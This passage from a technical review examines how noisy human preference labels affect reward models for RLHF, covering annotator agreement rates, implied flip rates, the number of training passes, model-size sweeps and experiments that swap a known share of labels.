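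Training length differs even more. Nakkiran and colleagues trained their ResNets on each image 4,000 times, whereas a reward model is commonly trained on each comparison once. After 50 passes, the network of Sun and colleagues had memorised few of its wrong labels. But these networks started from random weights, and a pretrained language model may memorise much faster. Liu and Lu found that larger networks memorised sooner, and the reward models of Zhu and colleagues began to overfit after one or two passes. We therefore can't tell from the number of passes alone whether a reward model has reached its threshold.

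The effect of size is also harder to isolate in reward models. Nakkiran and colleagues changed only the width of a network. A developer who compares reward models of 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters usually changes the depth and the quality of pretraining too. Better pretrained features could lower test error enough to hide a peak caused by the extra parameters.

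## Measurements of annotator disagreement: how noisy preference labels are

Researchers can't directly count the wrong labels in a preference dataset because they don't have the true reward to check them against. Instead, they ask two people to judge the same comparison and measure how often both choose the same response. People mostly agree 60–80% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. The rate depends on the task, the judges and how researchers count ties.

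### Agreement in the early studies

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) had labelers compare summaries of Reddit posts. They trained the labelers to match the researchers' judgements, gave them regular feedback and fired the lowest performers. Pairs of labelers still agreed only 72% of the time in the training data. Researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time (±4 points) on a subset of comparisons that they also judged, so careless labeling cannot fully explain the disagreement.

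Labelers' agreement with researchers depended heavily on difficulty, ranging from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Researchers who discussed comparisons with each other reached about 95% agreement, so much of their disagreement did not come from fixed differences in taste, although people can also agree after a discussion because one of them gives way.

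*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* covers a much wider range of tasks, with a team of about 40 contractors. Labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports lower agreement, about 63%, between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on only about 320 comparisons. Anthropic had chosen the crowdworkers for the quality of their writing rather than for agreement. The researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward models were several percentage points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

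### From agreement to a flip rate

The simplest model assumes that every comparison has a correct label and that each annotator independently flips it with probability $\varepsilon$. Two annotators then disagree exactly when one of them flips the label and the other does not, as *Structured Credal Learning* (2026) notes. The probability $a$ that they agree, and the flip rate it implies, are

$$a = 1-2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon = \frac{1-\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

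The table shows the results of this conversion for the early studies and two recent ones. Annotators for *TaP* (2025) compared responses from two language models on 300 prompts, and annotators for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) judged which of two arguments was more persuasive.

| Task and annotators | Agreement | Implied flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, two labelers (2020) | 72% | 0.17 |
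| Instructions, two training labelers (2022) | 72.6% | 0.16 |
| Instructions, two held-out labelers (2022) | 77.3% | 0.13 |
| Dialogue, researcher and crowdworker (2022) | 63% | 0.25 |
| Responses from two models, two annotators (2025) | about 80% | 0.11 |
| Persuasiveness, two annotators (2026) | 56% | 0.33 |

These flip rates resemble the 10–20% label noise of many double-descent experiments, but estimates converted from agreement rates can be too high or too low. The conversion assumes both judges are equally reliable. If Anthropic's researchers never made a mistake, the crowdworkers' flip rate would be 37% instead of 25%.

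Converting agreement to a flip rate also understates the noise when some comparisons are harder than others. Suppose half the pairs are obvious and the other half are so close that annotators choose at random. Agreement is then 75%, which converts to a flip rate of 0.15, although 25% of the labels are wrong. The Bradley–Terry model falls between this case and uniform flips. If true reward gaps are normally distributed, the model needs a standard deviation of about 2.4 to produce 73% agreement. About 20% of labels then contradict the true reward, compared with 16% under uniform flips. A linear reward head would reach its interpolation threshold at roughly 0.3 features per comparison for that standard deviation, according to Candès and Sur's boundary.

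Stiennon and colleagues found that replacing a single label with the majority choice of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. Voting would raise agreement to 78% under uniform independent flips and to about 75% under Bradley–Terry noise. It would not raise agreement at all if all the disagreement came from pairs where labelers were equally likely to choose either option. The measurement fits the first two models about equally well.

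Shared errors also make the conversion understate the noise, because two annotators who make the same mistake agree with each other. When two annotators disagree because their tastes differ, neither has made an error, but the conversion counts their disagreement as flips and so overstates the noise.

### Why recent figures are hard to compare

Published agreement rates depend heavily on how researchers treat ties. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two people who compared research ideas gave the same answer 44.0% of the time but chose opposite sides only 10% of the time. In most of their disagreements, one person chose a side and the other chose a tie. In *SocialArena* (2026), three annotators chose among four options and were unanimous on 39.18% of samples. That works out to 57% agreement between any two of them, compared with 25% for random guessing.

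Agreement also depends on what annotators are asked to judge. *Safe RLHF* (2023) found 61.65% agreement when a single label covered both helpfulness and safety, but 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when crowdworkers judged them separately. *RMB* (2024), a benchmark of reward models, reports 70% agreement for helpfulness and 86% for harmlessness.

Filtering can raise agreement further. Dataset builders often report a weighted Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement and penalises larger disagreements more. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after quality review. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.89 for 40,476 comparisons, after keeping only the three annotations per comparison that agreed best and removing comparisons on which even those three differed widely. *Diverging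 Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) restored the discarded annotations of HelpSteer2 and found a kappa of 0.389 for preferences. It found 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair. A high kappa after filtering measures agreement only on the remaining pairs, which are probably the easy ones.

Some researchers estimate noise with a model instead of a second annotator. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dialogue dataset. For about 25% of the training pairs, the average reward gap contradicted the human label. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the error-detection tool Cleanlab on several datasets. It flagged 38.97% of the samples in HH-RLHF and 47.77% in SHP, a dataset of online forum posts,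 but only 3.58% in HelpSteer, where annotators rate each response on a scale.

These percentages are not flip rates, because the tool apparently judged each response alone. Pan and colleagues train reward models on single responses, and their sample count for HH-RLHF is about twice its number of pairs. A good response that lost to a better one can then look mislabelled even though the annotator chose correctly.

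### Four sources of disagreement

When two responses are almost equally good, the same person may choose differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% where they had originally called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. A change to "about the same" counted as inconsistent. The sample is small, with a standard error of at least 5 points.

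Other evidence links close choices to noisy labels. Wang and colleagues sorted held-out pairs by the reward gap between responses, averaged over their ten reward models. GPT-4 agreed with 95.6% of the human labels in the group with the largest gaps and 54.4% in a group with gaps near zero. When annotators choose by chance, their choices are independent of one another, like the label flips in double-descent experiments. But chance choices are concentrated on close pairs, where a reward model that ranks the responses wrongly loses little true reward.

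Annotators may make slips because they are tired, rushed or lack the expertise to judge. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models such an annotator as judging some comparisons carefully and labeling the rest at random. Slips are the closest match to experiments that replace labels at random, because they can mislabel a pair with a large reward gap. One person's slips may cluster, but the regression theory suggests that clustering alone does not increase the expected damage.

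**Shared biases.** Annotators can also make the same mistake as each other. Anthropic's crowdworkers often preferred responses with web links that did not work, presumably because they did not click the links. If everyone prefers the longer response even when it is worse, a second annotator will repeat the wrong label and a majority vote will not correct it.

Biases that annotators share hardly resemble random label flips, and as in linear regression, neither more data nor a larger model removes them. Early stopping gives little protection either, because a reward model can learn to favor longer responses with a single weight in one pass over the data, far below the interpolation threshold. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators contain the same bias, so a model that learns it scores better on them.

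Some disagreement persists because people want different things. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators took opposite sides, with more than slight preferences, in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The amount of detail contributed to 38% and 44% of these conflicts, respectively, and unclear prompts to 20% and 22%. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed to only 14% and 24%. Differences in values matter too. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose among responses written to reflect different values, and their choices varied widely within every country.

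Whether annotator disagreement counts as label noise depends on what the labels are for. If annotators are meant to apply the developer's judgement, a label that departs from it is wrong. Labels can also serve as evidence, in which case a dissenting choice may be informative. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reads Anthropic's 2022 study as using labels this way. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats mistakes as noise but disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience as signal.

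When a reward model has no information about who judged each pair, lasting disagreement between annotators affects it much like random noise, because the label depends on which annotator happened to get the pair. But the disagreement is not completely random. In Anthropic's study, about 20 crowdworkers produced roughly 80% of the data and wrote their own prompts. A large model could learn to recognise a worker's writing style and predict that worker's preferences without memorising individual labels.

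### Telling the sources apart

A dataset with one anonymous choice per annotator is not enough to separate these sources of disagreement. Suppose annotators split 50–50 on a pair. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may always prefer A and half B, or nobody may have a preference but the form requires a choice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that all three cases produce identical data, so no statistical method can distinguish them.

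Asking the same person twice helps separate inconsistency from lasting differences between people. If two different people disagree 30% of the time and one person reverses their own choice 20% of the time, the remaining 10 points come from lasting differences. This method assumes that memory of the first answer doesn't influence the second. If it does, people will look more consistent than they are. Asking twice also cannot detect a bias that everyone shares. Letting annotators answer "no preference" reveals ties that a forced choice would hide.

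Repeated labels are expensive, and most preference datasets have only one label per pair. *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* (Lin, Lu and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many labels per pair are needed to estimate, to within 10 percentage points, the share of people who prefer one response to the other. When that share is between 30% and 70%, the estimate requires 81–97 labels at 95% confidence and 28–34 at 75% confidence.

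### The ceiling on held-out accuracy

Noise in the test labels limits the accuracy that any reward model can appear to have. Suppose a model ranks a share $A$ of pairs correctly and test labels flip with probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of whether the model is right. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$A_{\text{measured}} = (1-\varepsilon)A+\varepsilon(1-A) = \varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)A.$$

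With a noise rate of $\varepsilon = 0.16$, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly scores about 77% against the noisy labels, and a perfect model scores 84%. In the InstructGPT paper, reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6%. Correcting for the same noise rate would raise these figures to about 83% and 79%.

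Noisy test labels also make an interpolation peak look smaller. If true test error rises by 10 points near the threshold, measured error rises by 6.8 points at a flip rate of 0.16 and by 5 points at 0.25. A small dip in a reward model's held-out accuracy could therefore reflect a larger drop in true accuracy.

A model can agree with human labels more often than two people agree with each other, because both people make labeling errors and a perfect model would add none of its own. Agreement of 73% between people is therefore compatible with 84% measured accuracy for a model. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a language model matched the majority choice 72.0% of the time, although two people agreed only 56.0% of the time.

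The formula fails when label errors and model errors coincide. If a reward model has learned the annotators' preference for longer responses, its mistakes count as correct under test labels with the same bias, and measured accuracy can exceed true accuracy. The ceiling is also uncertain. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), which studies emotion labels, reports that estimates of this kind depend on the statistical method and are biased when each item has few annotations.

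### What training recovers when Bradley–Terry is wrong

The Bradley–Terry model can represent chance choices between close responses, but it generally can't represent the other sources of disagreement, even uniform label flips. Suppose A is clearly better than B, B is clearly better than C, and annotators flip 16% of all labels. The better response in each pair then wins 84% of the time, including when A is compared with C. But scores that exactly fit the win rates for A over B and B over C imply that A beats C 96.5% of the time.

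Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyze what training finds in such cases. They show that the expected preference loss equals a constant plus a weighted average, over all compared pairs, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true preference probability and the model's. This divergence measures how badly the model's probability approximates the true one. With unlimited data, training therefore finds the scores whose implied probabilities are closest to the true ones, with more weight on pairs that appear more often.

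The result depends on which comparisons the developer collects. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by 60% to 40%. If all three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. If the dataset contains only the first two pairs, the model fits both exactly and predicts that A beats C 69% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. Collecting more labels for the same two pairs or using a larger model would only increase the model's confidence in its wrong prediction.

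Reward models can also predict too strong a preference on pairs that they could represent well. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the reward gap between responses was about as large when annotators were divided as when agreement was high. Majority labels explain part of this, since a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote become the same label. Training on every annotator's label instead made the predictions more moderate but did not remove the problem.

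## Records of reward-model training: number of passes and model size

Human preference labels are noisy enough to produce a peak in test error, but only if training runs long enough to fit the incorrect labels. Developers rarely publish a reward model's final error on its training comparisons, which would show how close it came to interpolation. They do publish the number of passes through the data, and a few have described what happened when they trained for more passes.

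### One pass is the usual choice

Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained their summary reward models for one epoch. *RewardBench 2* lists several later teams that did the same to avoid overfitting, including those behind InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 assistant and Meta's Llama 2 (2023). *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) also trained its family of open reward models for one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, but a single epoch gave the best results.

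The most dramatic report is in Cohere's *Command A* (2025), which describes a language model for businesses. Cohere says that reward models tend to memorise their data and that a second epoch caused a "catastrophic collapse in performance". It gives no numbers for the collapse and does not specify whether accuracy, log loss or the resulting policy got worse. Memorisation is a plausible explanation, but the collapse does not show that the model had fitted all its labels, and Cohere does not report whether performance would have recovered after many more passes.

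Cohere responded by splitting the training into two stages. The first makes one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second uses about 350,000 better comparisons and a peak learning rate 13 times lower. Some of the training targets are probabilities instead of hard choices, such as 0.999 for the most reliable pairs and 0.5 for reliable ties. The loss for a target of 0.999 is lowest at a reward gap of 6.9, so training stops widening the gap there instead of widening it indefinitely, as it would with a hard label.

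### Why a single pass differs from the double-descent setting

The image classifiers that showed double descent trained on each image thousands of times. A network trained this way can lower its training loss by memorising a wrong label, because it trains on the same image and label again, which does not happen in a single pass over the data.

1. The developer draws a comparison that the model has not seen.
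2. The model scores both responses with its current weights, which depend only on earlier comparisons.
3. The loss measures how well the reward gap predicts the label.
4. An update changes the weights, and training never returns to this comparison.

Until the update, the new comparison is just like a held-out one. Let $z_t$ be the comparison at step $t$, $\theta_{t-1}$ the weights before the update and $\ell$ the loss on one comparison. If the comparisons are independent,

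$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell(\theta_{t-1}; z_t)\mid\theta_{t-1}\right] = L(\theta_{t-1}),$$

where $L$ is the average loss on new comparisons. The training loss therefore tracks the test loss, apart from random variation, and noisy labels keep both well above zero. A reward model that predicts 72% of new labels correctly also gets about 28% of its training labels wrong when it first meets them.

This equality no longer holds on a second pass. Take a pair with a true reward gap of 1, and suppose the model has learned this gap exactly, so that its average loss is 0.58. The update on the pair's only label then moves the predicted gap by 1 in the label's direction, to 2 if the annotator picked the better response and to 0 otherwise. On the second pass, the model's average loss on the same label is 0.28, while its average loss on a new annotator's label has risen to 0.67.

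A reward model could memorise labels even in a single pass. If every comparison had completely unrelated features, one large update per comparison could fit each label without disturbing the others. But memorising a label doesn't help with the rest of the pass, and any harm it does to predictions immediately raises the training loss. With the small learning rates that developers use, the effective model complexity of a single pass is probably far below the number of comparisons. Cohere's collapse, however, suggests that one exposure can leave a strong trace of individual labels.

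*The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) builds a general account of learning on this idea. It splits the test error of a network that trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset into the test error of a copy that gets new examples at every step, plus the gap between the two. In the main image experiments, the first network made 100 passes over 50,000 images, while the copy made one pass over 5 million. The gap stayed small until the first network had nearly fitted its training set.

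During the first pass over independent comparisons, a reward model trains under the same conditions as the copy, so the gap is zero. Its test error therefore depends on how quickly it learns from new comparisons. Larger pretrained models usually learn faster, so the framework gives no reason to expect a peak in test error as model size grows.

It also suggests that a second pass should be almost as useful as new data, which is the opposite of what Cohere saw. The image experiments may be a poor guide to reward-model training because their main results come from images without added label noise, and because a pretrained language model with billions of parameters may memorise a text after very few exposures.

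### When one pass repeats its data

The single-pass argument requires each comparison to be independent of the earlier ones, but comparisons in preference datasets often aren't. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked 4 to 9 responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of 9 responses gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in 8 of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's researchers initially shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted within a single pass.

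The pairs from one ranking share responses, and their labels are partly redundant. If a labeler ranks A above B and B above C, the label for A and C follows. Nine responses have 362,880 possible orders, so their 36 pairwise labels carry at most 18.5 bits of information, about half as much as 36 independent labels could. If a labeler carelessly puts the worst response first, all eight labels involving that response are wrong in the same direction, and memorising one of them lowers the loss on the other seven.

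The researchers fixed the problem by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same training step. The model then scores every response before any of the prompt's labels has changed its weights. Validation accuracy and log loss both improved greatly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* adds that averaging the loss over a prompt's pairs keeps prompts with many responses from dominating training.

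If two developers both report one epoch, one may therefore have trained on each response once and the other eight times. Prompts can also recur with different responses. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300 separate response pairs per prompt in its one-pass experiments on simulated preferences. Such a model trains on each response only once, but it could still memorise something about the prompt, such as which kind of answer its annotator liked.

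### Reward models trained for longer

*RewardBench 2* names several 2024 reward models that performed strongly after two or more passes, including Skywork-Reward and OffsetBias. It also reports its own experiment, which trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 270,000 comparisons labelled by GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and measured the model's average score on the paper's benchmark.

| Learning rate | One pass | Two passes | Three passes |
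|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |

A second pass raised scores by about 3 points at the two lower rates and lowered them by about 3 at the highest. Two other runs in the study with identical settings differed by about 1 point, so these changes are probably real. The gains were smaller with a different base model (0.3 points) and with a different dataset (1.1 points). Eight of the study's 18 best reward models had trained for two passes.

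The table is easier to read in terms of the learning rate multiplied by the number of passes, a product that corresponds to training time in the regression theory. Three passes at 1 × 10⁻⁶ and one pass at 3 × 10⁻⁶ have the same product, and both score 60.0. The best score comes at a product of 6 × 10⁻⁶, and every longer run scores lower. By this measure, one pass at the highest rate is longer training than three passes at the middle rate. The product is only a rough guide, because a high rate may also damage the pretrained features directly.

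The scores in the last row could reflect test error rising towards an interpolation peak, or ordinary overfitting well short of such a peak. Training error would help distinguish the two, but the table contains only benchmark scores. It shows no second descent, though three passes may be too few to reach one.

Longer reward-model training barely lowered the policies' scores. After reinforcement learning with the reward model that scored 49.8, the policy averaged 60.2 on a set of downstream tasks, compared with 60.7 for the policy whose reward model had trained for one pass at the same rate. The drop was larger when the researchers used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses, where the average fell from 51.5 to 48.0.

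In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter reward models for five epochs on three datasets of 18,000 to 100,000 comparisons. Accuracy on held-out comparisons did not fall significantly, which is the clearest counterexample to Cohere's collapse. They ran five epochs only to study training, and the reward models in their main experiments were usually trained for one or two.

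Their records also include the best available evidence on interpolation. For each training pair, they averaged the reward gap over the second to fifth epochs. Most of these averages were close to zero, whereas a memorised label would normally produce a large positive gap. On some pairs the average was strongly negative, meaning that the model scored the rejected response much higher even after training on the label several times. In most of these cases the rejected response was the longer one. These reward models were not interpolating, even though they had at least about 70,000 parameters per comparison.

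### What could reconcile the reports

Learning rate explains the pattern within *RewardBench 2*, but it probably does not explain why Cohere saw a collapse and Singhal and colleagues did not. Cohere's peak rate was four times as high, but each of its updates averaged over at least 1,024 comparisons, whereas Singhal and colleagues averaged over 4. Singhal and colleagues' reward models therefore took many more steps per comparison. A more likely explanation is that they apparently used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small matrices added to them. A model with fewer adjustable parameters has less capacity to memorise labels.

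Dataset size probably matters too. A single pass over 18,000 comparisons may end before the model has learned the general pattern, so a second pass gives it more time. After one pass over 4 million, the model may already have learned most of the pattern and have mainly individual labels left to memorise. Consistent with this, Skywork trained the first version of its reward model for two passes over about 80,000 comparisons and the second version for one pass over far more. But in *RewardBench 2*, a second pass helped more on 270,000 comparisons than on 80,000 at the same learning rate, so dataset size cannot be the whole explanation.

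Label noise might explain that exception. GPT-4o labelled the larger dataset, and one automatic judge is probably more consistent than a mixture of sources. If its labels follow learnable rules, a second pass does less harm because there are fewer random errors to memorise. GPT-4o could still be consistently wrong, but those mistakes would lower the reward model's benchmark score after one pass too.

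Developers may also be using different metrics. If further training only widens the reward gaps, log loss can rise sharply while accuracy stays the same. A developer who tracks log loss could then report severe overfitting where one who tracks accuracy finds no change.

OpenAI saw a similar split when it trained InstructGPT to imitate written demonstrations, before any reinforcement learning. Validation loss rose after one epoch, but training for more epochs improved both reward-model scores and human ratings. Singhal and colleagues report accuracy but not log loss, so their result does not rule out some overfitting. However, most training gaps are near zero, so a large rise in overconfidence seems unlikely.

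Early stopping also makes the number of epochs a poor guide to how long a model trained. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) made at least two passes over three public preference datasets but kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. That checkpoint could come from any point in the run. This gives some of the protection of the single gradient step in Zhu and colleagues' bandit, but the stopping point depends on validation loss.

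### Sweeps of model size and dataset size

Varying model size is a more direct way to look for a peak. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 human comparisons. Validation accuracy rose by about 1.8 percentage points with each doubling of model size and by about 1.1 points with each doubling of data. If these rates hold across the whole range, accuracy rises by about 11 points from the smallest model to the largest and by about 3 from the smallest dataset to the largest. They report no dip in accuracy as model size or data increases.

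Noisy labels were also useful in this setting. Comparisons where the labeler expressed low confidence helped less than the others, but leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Removing comparisons from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either. But pooling weak sources has limits. *Skywork-Reward-V2* found that a reward model trained on almost all the popular public preference datasets did no better than one trained on the paper's own curated mixture.

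The largest sweep on human judgements used votes instead of paid annotation. Wang and colleagues collected about 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites, and treated the answer with more net votes as preferred. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters and used each pair only once.

Training loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data. After about 12.6 million pairs, the largest model's loss dropped suddenly. The model had more likely become better at predicting votes than started to memorise, because the pairs were new. In a run that repeated its data, such a drop could mean memorisation.

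Results on other test sets depended on what they measured:

- When one response contained a planted flaw, such as a factual error, log loss fell steadily with more data at all three sizes.
- On questions with checkable answers, the 72-billion-parameter model improved throughout. The 7-billion-parameter model got worse on some of the harder tests, and the smallest model improved on none.
- On subjective preferences, log loss soon levelled off or even rose as the training data grew, and the largest model did no better than the middle one.

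Interpolation is unlikely to explain why the test loss rose with more data, although the rise resembles the sample-size version of double descent. Training never reused a pair, and accuracy on held-out Stack Exchange pairs kept improving. Wang and colleagues suspect that the voters' tastes differed from those of the people or models who labelled the subjective tests.

Early in training, the model was right on 82% of held-out pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy then rose steadily on the pairs where the shorter answer was preferred and stayed about the same on the others. The model was relying less on length, which would lower its scores on tests whose labels favour long responses. When scores were adjusted for length and formatting, the largest model did better than the middle one on most of the subjective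 tests. Extra training data still did not help, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

They also fine-tuned ordinary language models on the three public datasets, without the Stack Exchange stage. Fine-tuned on about 7,000 comparisons, the 72-billion-parameter model predicted human choices in Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots, with 64.8% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model. With 800,000 comparisons from another source, the figures were 68.1% and 66.2%. The larger model was more accurate in both cases, even though it had about 10 million parameters per comparison in the smaller dataset.

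### Why a smooth curve is weak evidence

These sweeps might never have crossed an interpolation threshold. The table compares their sizes with the amount of data.

| Sweep | Model sizes | Comparisons | Parameters per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, one pass | 160 million to 13 billion | 8,000 to 64,000 | 2,500 to 1.6 million |
| Wang and colleagues, one pass over votes | 1.5, 7 and 72 billion | 15 million | 100 to 4,800 |
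| Wang and colleagues, fine-tuning with early stopping | 7 and 72 billion | 7,000 to 800,000 | 9,000 to 10 million |

Every model in the table would be well past the interpolation threshold if parameter count determined it, but most or all would be below it if the threshold depended on the ability to fit the labels within the actual training run. We would expect a smooth curve in either case, and such a curve doesn't show how a reward model would behave if training continued to interpolation.

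Even a sweep that crosses the threshold could miss the peak. With the same signal and noise as in the earlier example, the isotropic regression formula gives an excess risk of 0.5 at 0.35 features per example, 2.3 at 0.7, 3.9 at 1.4 and 3.8 at 2.8. Testing only these four sizes would show a curve that rises and levels off, although the risk is infinite at a ratio of 1. Adjacent model sizes differ by a factor of about two on average among the seven models of Stiennon and colleagues, and by factors of about 5 and 10 in *WorldPM*.

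Better pretrained features in the larger models could also offset a dip in accuracy. In the 2020 sweep, each doubling of model size raised measured accuracy by 1.8 points. If 16% of the test labels are wrong at random, a loss of 2.6 points in true accuracy lowers measured accuracy by about 1.8 points. A dip of that size would therefore leave two neighbouring models with about the same measured accuracy, and a smaller dip would only reduce the gain between them.

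Singhal and colleagues found only a marginal gain when they went from 7 to 13 billion parameters, but they also switched from Llama to Llama 2, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. A cleaner experiment would keep the pretrained model fixed, vary the number of trainable parameters (for example by changing the size of LoRA's added matrices), and train each version until it stopped fitting more labels.

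Tuning also hides peaks. For their reward models, Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, and kept the model that did best on validation data. Choosing the learning rate this way is much like choosing a ridge penalty by cross-validation, which removes the peak in linear regression. Choosing among seeds discards unlucky runs, which should be most common near the threshold. Both are sensible ways to build a reward model, but they make a sweep less likely to show a peak that would appear without them.

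## Experiments on reward models with deliberately corrupted labels

Records of ordinary training don't show how many labels were wrong. Several research groups have therefore corrupted a known share of the labels in a preference dataset and trained reward models on the result. Their experiments measure how much wrong labels degrade reward models in training runs of realistic length, but few of those runs were long enough to test for interpolation.

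### Swapping labels in HH-RLHF

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) first had fifty crowdworkers choose between pairs of AI responses and explain some of their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. The crowdworkers missed 91% of these swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness. If people do not notice a reversed choice, wrong labels can enter a dataset without anyone objecting, so Wu then measured how much such labels matter.

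The second experiment used Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of its 160,800 training comparisons and trained two networks on each version for one epoch. The networks were DeBERTa-v3-base, which has 86 million parameters and processes text but does not generate it, and Gemma-2-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model. The 8,552 test comparisons kept their original labels.

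DeBERTa's pairwise accuracy fell by 0.9 points when 10% of the preference labels were swapped, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50% the labels carry no information, and accuracy dropped by 17.4 points to chance level. The average reward gap between chosen and rejected test responses shrank at much lower swap rates. Wu estimates from a fitted curve that the gap halved at 16.3% for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma.

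### Why accuracy barely moves

Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers response A to response B. If an experimenter swaps a random fraction $s$ of the labels, the share of labels that favour A becomes

$$p_s = \tfrac12 + (1-2s)\left(p-\tfrac12\right).$$

As long as $s$ is below one half, $p_s$ stays on the same side of one half as $p$. If 80% of annotators prefer A, 68% of the labels still favour A after 20% are swapped. A reward model with unlimited data would therefore rank every pair as before, but with a smaller score gap, which falls from 1.39 to 0.75 in this example. Part of the shrinkage that Wu measured is a correct response to less decisive labels, and a developer who normalises the scores before training a policy would undo it.

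With limited data, accuracy also falls because each label carries less information. Keeping the same precision takes roughly $1/(1-2s)^2$ times as many comparisons when a fraction $s$ of the labels is swapped, a factor that appears in the theory of Im and Li. At 30% swaps the factor is 6.25, so Wu's 160,800 comparisons carried about as much information as 26,000 unswapped ones. In the summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues, doubling the data added about 1.1 points of accuracy. At that rate, swaps of 10%, 20% and 30% should lower accuracy by about 0.7, 1.6 and 2.9 points. Wu's losses are somewhat larger, but the datasets differ, and most of the drop seems to come from having less information.

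Changes that cancel out also don't show up in accuracy. With 10% of the training labels swapped, DeBERTa ranked 11.3% of test pairs differently from the model trained on the original labels. Accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, so about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. Some of these reversals would probably occur between any two training runs. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the true losses in accuracy are twice the measured ones.

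Comparing two models pair by pair is more sensitive than comparing their average accuracy. With a standard paired test, Wu detected 10% corruption in 64% of comparisons between single models, and 20% corruption every time. The test requires a reward model trained on clean labels, which developers rarely have. Paired testing would also be a good way to look for a small interpolation peak between two model sizes.

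Wu found no sign that DeBERTa had memorised the swapped labels. The share of confident, correct predictions on test pairs fell from 39% with the original labels to almost zero when half the labels were swapped, and confident wrong predictions did not increase. We would expect them to increase near an interpolation threshold, since a model that fits random labels makes confident mistakes on new data.

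The corrupted models became more dependent on length, with the correlation between a response's score and its length rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of the labels swapped. Weaker labels may leave a simple feature like length with more influence over the ranking. Rankings within a prompt also got worse. When Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the benefit over random choice shrank as corruption increased and vanished at 50%. Rescaling scores cannot change which response comes first, so a change in scale cannot explain this loss.

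### Two architectures are not a size sweep

Gemma has 23 times as many parameters as DeBERTa, and Wu suggests that greater capacity may explain Gemma's higher half-point. But the two networks also differ in architecture, pretraining and learning rate, and any of these could change how quickly the reward gap grows in a single pass. A comparison of only two model sizes also could not reveal a peak between them.

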